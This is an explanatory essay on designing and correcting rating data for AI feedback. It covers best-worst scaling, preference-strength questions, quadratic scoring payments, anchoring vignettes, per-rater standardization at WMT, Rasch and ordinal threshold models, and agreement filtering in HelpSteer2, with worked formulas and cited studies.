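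A response that appears eight times and is the best five times and the worst once scores 4/8, or 0.5.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point scale from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". Online workers judged how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were, giving about 64,000 answers in each format. Across repeated random splits of the answers into halves, the term rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Individual ratings were much less stable. When workers rated a term again a few minutes to a few days later, 37% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points.

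Best-worst scaling needed three answers per term in each half to reach a correlation of 0.95, while ratings needed ten. But each best-worst answer involves reading four terms, so workers read 12 terms for every 10 they would have read to rate them. The extra reading hardly matters for two-word phrases, but reading is most of the work of judging a 500-word chatbot response, so best-worst scaling might not save any effort there.

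To see how much of the gain comes from the extra reading, we can use a standard formula for the effect of collecting more ratings. If the reliability is r and we collect k times as many ratings, the expected reliability is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Four times as many ratings would raise their reliability from 0.95 to about 0.99, so the extra reading could explain the whole overall advantage of best-worst scaling. But it can't fully explain the advantage for positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong". Reliability for these phrases was 0.17 with ratings and 0.79 with best-worst scaling, and four times as many ratings would raise it to only about 0.45. There were just 83 of these phrases, but the results suggest that comparisons help most with items that are hard to place on a scale.

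Because reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing, Hollis and Westbury (2018), in *When is best-worst best?*, tested whether scores for 1,040 words predicted people's behavior, such as how quickly they recognize a word. Best-worst scores usually predicted behavior better than ratings did, and needed less data. There were also signs that the two formats measure somewhat different things, so their scores may not be interchangeable. About 30% of the online participants failed checks for careless answers, which suggests that best-worst tasks need such checks too.

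A language model can also do best-worst scaling. *You are an expert annotator* (Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 judge the intensity of joy, anger, fear and sadness in tweets. On average, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 with best-worst scaling, 0.77 with paired choices, and at most 0.66 with rating scales. However, the human scores came from best-worst scaling with the same sets of four tweets, which gave that method an advantage. Part of the benefit came from seeing several tweets together. On a five-point scale with a phrase for every point, the correlation rose from about 0.57 to 0.66 when GPT-3.5 rated four tweets per prompt instead of one. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with a current model.

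For AI feedback, best-worst scaling suits comparing several responses to the same prompt, or comparing a large set of requests for harm. An item's score depends on which items appear with it. A dangerous response can score 1 if the responses shown with it are always worse. A response can also score 1 whether it is slightly better or far better than the others, as long as the difference is obvious.

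### How much better, without "much better"

A slider lets raters show the strength of a preference by dragging a marker toward one response. It removes the phrases between the ends, but its main benefit is that raters can make finer distinctions than a few answer options allow. Each rater still has to decide how far to drag the marker for a given difference, so the personal habits that Raj found on PRISM's scale remain, as does the influence of the previous item.

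Another approach is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose a rater ranks three responses A, B and C, in that order, and says that the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for B over C. B's score must then be closer to C's than to A's. More such answers narrow down the scores further. *ResponseRank* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength can determine the scores up to the choice of zero and unit. This gives an interval scale without asking raters for numbers or intensity words.

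*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* tested whether such answers improve training, using GPT-4.1 in place of human raters. The researchers paired 5,000 preferences at random and asked GPT-4.1 which preference in each pair was stronger. Excluding ties, its answers matched the order implied by earlier numerical scores 75.4% of the time. Those scores also came from language models, so this figure doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 was right.

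The researchers then trained language models directly on the preferences. In comparisons scored by a reward model, the model that used GPT-4.1's answers beat one trained without margins 62.2% of the time, while a model with margins taken from the numerical scores beat it 56.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate test of chatbot responses, the lead was only 11.1% to 10.4%, with margins of error above one percentage point. The new labels also barely changed how often the model predicted the preferred response (63.0%, compared with 62.8% without margins).

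This experiment doesn't show that people can compare preferences reliably. Having a person read four responses for a single answer would also be expensive. A developer could reduce the cost by asking about two pairs that the rater has just judged and so has already read.

*ResponseRank* estimates how strong a preference is without asking another question. People often choose faster when their preference is strong, so the software can record how long each choice takes. Because some people work faster than others, the method ranks choices by speed only within groups, such as one rater's choices. In experiments with simulated response times, it needed 61 to 83% as much data as ordinary training to perform equally well. With real raters, a slow choice could mean that the responses were long.

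A developer could also ask, "Out of 100 other raters, how many would choose the same response?" This is the quantity that the Bradley-Terry model needs. If a rater's answer is p as a share of 1, the corresponding difference in scores is

gap = log(p / (1 − p))

The developer can check these estimates by asking other raters. The estimates may well be too high, because people tend to underestimate how much others differ from them. They also measure how many people are expected to agree, not how large the difference is, and the difference can be small even when almost everyone agrees. The argument for this question comes from the formula, so a developer should run a trial before relying on it.

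### Paying for honest probabilities

Some judgments have an outcome that somebody can check later. A pharmacist can look for errors in medical advice, and a programmer can run code on hidden tests. In these cases, raters can give a percentage instead of choosing "likely", and the developer can pay them according to the quadratic scoring rule:

score = 1 − (q − o)²

Here q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Developers use the same squared penalty to train models to report their confidence.

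Suppose a rater believes there is a 70% chance that a pharmacist will find an error:

| Stated probability | Score if there is an error | Score if there is none | Average score the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

As in that training, the honest report has the highest average. If the rater's real belief is p, the expected score is

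1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the rater reports, and it is smallest when q equals p. The distance between q and o has to be squared, because otherwise raters would earn more by exaggerating. If the penalty were the distance itself, a rater who believes the probability is 70% would score 0.58 on average by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

The rule only weakly discourages small departures from honesty. If a perfect score earns a $1 bonus, saying 90% instead of an honest 70% costs this rater only 4 cents on average. A rater who dislikes risk might also report 50%, because that guarantees 75 cents whatever the pharmacist finds. The rule can't make an uninformed rater accurate, but a record of scores will help the developer find the raters who know the subject.

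The developer doesn't have to check every answer, but should check a random sample. If the pharmacist sees only answers that raters consider risky, raters can avoid a check by reporting low probabilities, and nobody will discover the errors that every rater missed.

This method doesn't work for matters of taste, because no later event will settle whether a poem is moving. The developer could treat the majority's opinion as the outcome, but this would reward raters for predicting the majority. Someone who loves the poem and expects others to dislike it would earn more by hiding their own view. The same problem arises when people disagree about what counts as harmful because their values differ. A developer can still pay raters for predicting what others will choose, as long as raters give their own preference separately and the payment doesn't depend on it.

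### Having everyone rate the same examples

Anchoring vignettes keep the rating words but measure how each person uses them. Survey participants rate their own situation and then several fictional people or events on the same scale. In *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, for example, people rate their last visit to a doctor from "very good" to "very bad", and then fictional visits, including one where the patient waits for hours.

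King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese participants reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office in a free election. Participants also rated how much say five fictional people without clean drinking water had. One supported a candidate who was about to win and fix the problem, while another couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese participants gave themselves less say than they gave the person who suffered in silence. When King and colleagues compared each participant's answer with that participant's ratings of the fictional people, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

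For AI feedback, the examples would be responses that every rater grades. Suppose two raters grade the same two examples and then one new response each:

| | Weaker example | Stronger example | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous rater | okay (3) | very good (5) | X: good (4) |
| Strict rater | very bad (1) | bad (2) | Y: okay (3) |

The usual codes put X ahead of Y, 4 to 3. King and colleagues instead compare each new grade with the grades the same rater gave the examples. The code is 1 if the new grade is below the weaker example's grade, 2 if level with it, 3 if between the two examples' grades, 4 if level with the stronger example's grade, and 5 if above it. X gets a 3 and Y gets a 5, so Y is the better response. These codes use only the order of each rater's grades, so the two raters can have completely different thresholds.

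With J examples, there are 2J + 1 positions where a new response can fall. If a rater gives several examples the same grade, some of these positions can't be told apart. For instance, if a rater calls two examples and the new response "good", the response could belong anywhere from 2 to 4 of the five positions. The examples should therefore cover the range of quality that raters usually see. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used four examples for a five-point scale so that one would fall between each pair of neighboring answers.

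Examples can also correct a slider:

corrected grade = (grade − weaker example) / (stronger example − weaker example)

If a rater puts the examples at 50 and 90 and a new response at 80, its corrected grade is 0.75. If another rater puts the examples at 20 and 60 and a new response at 70, its corrected grade is 1.25. This version assumes that raters differ only in where their scales start and how widely they space their grades.

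*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, reports that surveys usually included five to seven examples per question, and recommends showing them in random order. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tested pictures because written examples make surveys longer and more demanding. The burden should be smaller for professional raters, because someone who grades 200 responses would need to grade only five examples in addition, although new subjects might need new examples.

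King and colleagues found that simply asking people which example was closest worked less well, partly because they had trouble remembering all the examples. This might be easier for raters who can see the examples on screen.

### When the examples mislead

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each rater uses the words the same way for the examples as for everything else. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all raters see the same level of quality in each example, apart from random error.

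King and colleagues describe how the second assumption can fail. They considered using a person who could run 20 kilometers as an example of good health, but in pretests in sub-Saharan Africa, some people thought anyone who ran that far must be peculiar or even mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five. Similarly, one rater might see a refusal to answer a risky question as a strong example and another as a weak one. The correction would then treat a disagreement about values as a difference in how the raters use words.

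Formal tests have often rejected the assumptions. *Slipping anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) rejected both for older English people's reports of their cognitive and physical functioning, though a less strict test didn't reject response consistency for cognition. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* studied people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, but within some countries people saw the examples the same way. Developers should therefore be especially careful when using examples to compare raters from different countries.

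According to *Anchoring Vignettes*, a correction can still help when response consistency fails, as long as the remaining bias is smaller than the original one. Suppose a rater grades ordinary responses 2 points too high and the examples 1.5 points too high. Subtracting 1.5 leaves the ordinary grades only 0.5 points too high. But if the rater grades ordinary responses just 0.5 points too high, the same subtraction leaves them 1 point too low.

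Response consistency may be easier to achieve with AI feedback than in surveys. Survey participants have to judge themselves and fictional people by the same standard, while raters judge AI responses in both the examples and their ordinary work. Raters might still take more care with the examples if they recognize them as a test, so the developer should mix the two together.

### Using an outside reference

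Vignettes are a substitute for an outside measurement, which is better if the developer can afford one. King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone they knew across a road. The answers were almost the same in both countries, but an eye test showed that vision was worse in China. Correcting the answers with vignettes gave the same ranking as the eye test.

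For AI responses, an outside reference could be the number of factual errors an expert finds or the minutes an editor needs to make a response usable. These measures don't require people to agree on what "good" means, but they take skilled work and cover only part of what people want. For example, a response with no factual errors may still fail to answer the question. King and colleagues warn that very concrete questions about broad concepts often make measurements more reliable but not more valid.

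A developer can check a small sample of ratings against a reference measure, such as the time needed to fix a piece of code. If one team calls code "good" when it takes five minutes to fix and another team uses the same word for code that takes 40, their grades aren't comparable. The developer could then ask raters to choose between pairs of answers instead, or give them fixed examples of what each word means.

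The best design depends on what the developer needs to learn:

| Task | What to ask | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the better of two responses | a choice, with the order randomized and an option to reject both | doesn't measure strength |
| Rank several responses to one prompt, or many requests by harm | the best and worst of four | more reading, and scores depend on the other items |
| Measure preference strength | which of two preferences is stronger | little evidence from human raters |
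| Estimate the chance of a checkable error | a percentage, paid by the quadratic rule | someone has to check a random sample |
| Compare grades from different raters or teams | ordinary grades plus fixed examples | raters must see the examples in the same way |
| Judge taste or contested values | the rater's own choice, with a separate estimate of how many others would agree | people may misjudge how much others differ |

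## Can the labels be corrected after collection?

Better questions and shared examples help only with new data. A developer with a finished dataset can use only what was recorded: which rater gave each label, what else that rater judged, and sometimes written comments or response times.

### Standardizing each rater

The simplest correction expresses each grade relative to the rater's other grades:

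z = (grade − rater's average grade) / standard deviation of the rater's grades

Suppose a generous rater averages 4.2 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a strict rater averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Standardizing turns the generous rater's "good" (4) into −0.25 and the strict rater's "okay" (3) into 0.5, so the "okay" ranks higher. Standardizing doesn't correct uneven gaps between words, because it subtracts the same number from all of a rater's codes and divides them all by the same number.

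The organizers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, began ranking systems by standardized scores in 2017. Raters scored translated sentences from 0 to 100. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows how the correction can go wrong when raters see items of different quality:

| Scores in a batch | Standardized value of a 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
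| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

The rater may have been equally strict in all three batches. If the second batch contained a terrible translation and the third an excellent one, standardizing treats a difference in translation quality as a difference in strictness. When two raters have no items in common, we can't tell from their scores alone whether the one with the higher average was more generous or judged better translations.

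The problem affected real WMT rankings. In 2019, the organizers began having some raters score sentences within whole documents, so a batch often couldn't include every translation system. Knowles recalculated the rankings without the scores of human translations, a change that shouldn't affect how the machine systems compare with each other. The groups of systems that differed significantly changed in 12 of the 25 rankings based on documents, but in only one of the 21 based on separate sentences, where nearly every batch included every system.

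Many of the changes were small, but one English–German comparison reversed. A system called AFRL was significantly better than one called PROMT when Knowles divided the human translations' scores by 1.5, but significantly worse when she divided them by 2, even though she left both systems' own scores unchanged.

### Using items that everyone rated

A developer can avoid this problem by calculating each rater's average and standard deviation from items that all the raters judged. At WMT in 2022, raters in six language pairs scored a shared set of about 100 sentences. The shared set made up about 3% of the median English–Chinese rater's work and 11% of the median English–Japanese rater's. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, recommend using such sets for standardization. Such sets resemble anchoring vignettes but consist of ordinary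 items.

Standardizing can't correct every habit that the shared sets revealed. One rater's 100 scores all fell between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A one-point difference between two of these scores, which might be six pixels on the slider, becomes 1.3 standard deviations after the correction. It then has as much influence as a 26-point difference from a rater whose standard deviation is 20.

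Other raters used only a few points near the slider's tick marks, and standardizing their scores doesn't remove those clusters. Raters also ranked the translations differently. The median rank correlation between pairs of English–Japanese raters was only 0.25, so correcting for differences in strictness would leave much of their disagreement.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested how much standardizing helps. It used nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, who had marked errors as "minor" or "major". Riley and colleagues suspect that one rater's minor error was sometimes another's major error. They simulated many smaller studies and measured how often a repeat study preserved the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first.

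Standardizing made the rankings more repeatable, but sometimes only slightly, and Riley and colleagues recommend it weakly. It helped most when a few raters did most of the rating, or when different raters judged different systems' translations of the same document. Having one rater judge every system's translation of a document helped much more than standardizing, and roughly doubled repeatability for English–German. If raters share a bias, a repeatable ranking can still be wrong.

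Researchers still standardize scores, for example in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025). In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues try to make standardizing unnecessary. Their raters see several translations side by side and score each one on a scale with printed descriptions, and the final ranking uses plain averages. Showing three translations instead of one reduced the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points, but the difference between one rater's repeated scores rose from 9.7 to 10.5. Translations also scored slightly lower when a stronger one was on the screen, so the developer still needs to vary which translations appear together.

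### Estimating quality and severity together

Standardizing treats the codes as measurements. A threshold model instead estimates the quality of each response, the strictness of each rater and the cut-off points between words, all from the same data. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, uses this formula:

log(probability of word k / probability of the word below it) = θ − α − τₖ

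Here θ is the quality of the response, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold between the two words. Suppose the words are "poor", "okay" and "good", with thresholds at −1 and 1, and the response has a quality of 1:

| | poor | okay | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with severity 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Rater with severity 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The model can then estimate the quality from a label. A single "okay" best fits a quality of 0 if it comes from the first rater and 1 if it comes from the stricter one.

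The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, but the usual codes still affect the result. If the same raters grade every response, this formula always ranks the responses by the sum of their codes (1, 2, 3 and so on), wherever the thresholds are. In the earlier example with five raters, it would still put the response with three "very good" and two "very bad" grades ahead of the one that everybody called "OK". An ordinal logistic model, the kind behind Afsharrad and colleagues' learned thresholds, can give a different order. With a severity for each rater added, its formula is

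P(word k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − α − ζₖ))

where ζₖ is the upper threshold of word k.

Both models need raters to share items. Suppose one team rates only responses 1 to 50 and another rates only 51 to 100. If we add 1 to the second team's severities and 1 to the quality of all its responses, θ − α stays the same for every label, and so does every predicted probability. So we can't tell a stricter team with better responses from a more lenient team with worse ones. The raters at HelpSteer3's two contractors also worked on different prompts, so a threshold model can't settle why their labels differed.

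Raters' severity can be compared even if they don't all judge the same items, as long as shared items link them all, directly or through other raters. Riley and colleagues had raters A, B and C judge one group of English–German documents, B, C and D the next, and so on, which linked all seven raters. Their six English–Chinese raters worked in two separate teams of three. A model could compare severity within each team, but comparing raters across teams would require an assumption, such as that both sets of translations were equally good on average.

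Using a single severity value for each rater also assumes that strictness shifts every threshold equally, so it can't describe a rater who differs from others only in when they choose "much better". And it corrects a rater's high harm scores in the same way whether the rater uses the words differently or actually judges the harm differently.

### How severe are language models?

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the Rasch model to compare language models with human raters. In their data, more than 11,000 people had answered ten questions about social media comments. The questions ranged from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide, so the formula also subtracts a difficulty for each question. A rater with high severity here is one who is reluctant to choose the more hateful answer.

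Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. All nine had lower severity than the median person, which means they rated comments as hateful more readily. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher severity (a correlation of 0.52). The models were rating text written by people, so their severity could differ when they judge AI outputs.

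A single severity value per model didn't fully describe the models' answers. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their severity predicted, but generally less readily labeled comments as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide. Based on individual examples, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpreted the questions about extreme content more literally. If so, subtracting a constant from a model's harm scores would make them more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

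Severity also depended on the prompt. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.84. A developer who corrects an LLM judge's scores would have to re-estimate its severity after changing the prompt.

The fitted thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were also out of order. In the Rasch model, this means at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment is. The human data had a similar problem, and researchers had already reduced these questions to two answers for people. Raters can still agree closely when thresholds are out of order. The models' agreement about violence was 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

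### Does deleting disagreement fix the labels?

Agreement is an even weaker guide after a developer has deleted the answers that disagree. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between raters / average squared difference expected by chance)

Wang and colleagues raised agreement (kappa) from 0.489 to 0.843 with filtering that included dropping the 10% of pairs whose three closest answers were still more than 2 points apart. Excluding ties as well raised kappa to 0.878.

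To see how much of this rise the deletions could produce, we can apply similar rules to raters who choose at random. Suppose three raters each pick one of the codes −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 have a spread of 2 or less. All three raters are on the same side of the scale in 54 of those, and the other six are ties.

| | Random raters | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0 | 0.489 |
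| After dropping answers that are far apart | 0.83 | 0.843 |
| After also dropping ties | 0.86 | 0.878 |

These figures for random ratings treat the codes as distances. If the two "slightly better" options count as only one step apart, the figures are 0.76 and 0.77. Either way, raters who never read the responses would seem to agree strongly.

HelpSteer2's raters clearly weren't choosing at random, because their raw agreement (a kappa of 0.489) was well above 0. The small number of dropped pairs is weaker evidence. If raters chose at random, the rule would drop 72% of pairs with three raters but none with five, because at least three of five raters always choose the same side and so are within 2 points of each other. The raw kappa is therefore better evidence about the raters than the two higher figures.

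Deletion can also hide a difference in how raters use the words. Suppose three raters call a response "much better" (3) and a fourth, who is always one step more cautious, calls it "better" (2). The rule keeps the three 3s and drops the 2. The remaining labels agree, but the fourth rater still uses the phrases differently. If this happens on many pairs, the developer loses the answers needed to estimate that rater's thresholds.

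Dropping pairs that raters disagree on may improve a reward model by removing mistakes. But Knowles and Lo warn that selecting raters for agreement can also remove valid differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects. It is safer to keep the original answers and store the filtered labels separately.

### Rescoring from a rater's comment

Written comments can show that two raters noticed the same fault but chose different words for it. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate answers to questions about news articles as "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", and explain their choice. For one answer, some workers disagreed about whether the missing information was major or minor, even though they pointed to the same missing sentences.

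The researchers gave GPT-4 the article, the worker's label and comment, any sentences the worker had listed as missing, and a scoring guide. The guide's instructions were to start from 100 and deduct 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one. Developers can write or change such a guide after the raters finish. The labels "complete" and "missing all" kept fixed scores because the comments accompanying them rarely added detail.

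Three experts scored 145 of the judgments using the same guide, and Wadhwa and colleagues compared several methods with the experts' average:

| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Fixed codes: 100, 70, 30, 0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 reads each comment, without the guide | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 reads each comment, with the guide | 8.1 |
| Fixed codes from GPT-4's averages: 100, 78.6, 50.9, 0 | 8.4 |

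The last row suggests that most of the improvement came from better codes for the four labels. Replacing the codes accounts for 1.7 of the 2 points gained, and reading each comment individually adds only 0.3. The original code of 70 for "missing minor" was a poor choice for this comparison because it was the lowest value the guide allowed.

The comments did help GPT-4 distinguish between answers within the "missing minor" group, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts'. Within "missing major", the correlation was only 0.20, but the experts barely agreed with each other there either. Across the whole dataset, rescoring didn't bring the workers' judgments closer together (the correlation between workers was 0.33 before and 0.32 after). Wadhwa and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because they wanted to keep real differences of opinion.

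GPT-4 could also replace a worker's judgment with its own. Because it saw the article, it could judge how important a missing sentence was even if the worker hadn't said. The experts' scores can't rule this out, since they show how other people interpreted the comment, not what the worker meant. A developer could ask some of the original raters to score their own comments with the guide, then compare their scores with GPT-4's. Running GPT-4 with and without the article would show how much the article changes its scores.

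### Inferring strength from other signals

If the comments are missing too, a developer may still be able to infer how strong a preference was. *ResponseRank* can rank preferences by strength using response time or agreement between raters. It then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps, without fixing the size of the gaps as a margin would.

Suppose a rater made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the method treats the faster one as stronger. If the reward model's score gaps for the two choices are g₁ and g₂, the probability of the observed order is

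P = e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)

Training raises this probability. It is 0.49 when the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, and 0.22 when the gaps are swapped, so training favors a larger gap for the faster choice. The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of 0, which pushes both gaps to be positive. With only one choice in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

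Besides running simulations, the researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a real dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. Using agreement among the raters as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, by 3 percentage points over ordinary training. It also matched the accuracy of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. The raters' stated strength of preference ("slight" or "clear") added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

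Response time didn't help, even when the method compared choices only within one rater and among texts of similar length. The raters also filled in reasons and other ratings, so the recorded times covered more than the choice itself. Times from a simpler task might work better.

Agreement among raters doesn't always indicate a strong preference, since they can all agree on a slight one. Collecting four judgments per pair also costs more than collecting one, so needing 30% fewer pairs saves money only if the developer already has the four judgments. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the better reward model leads to a better language model.
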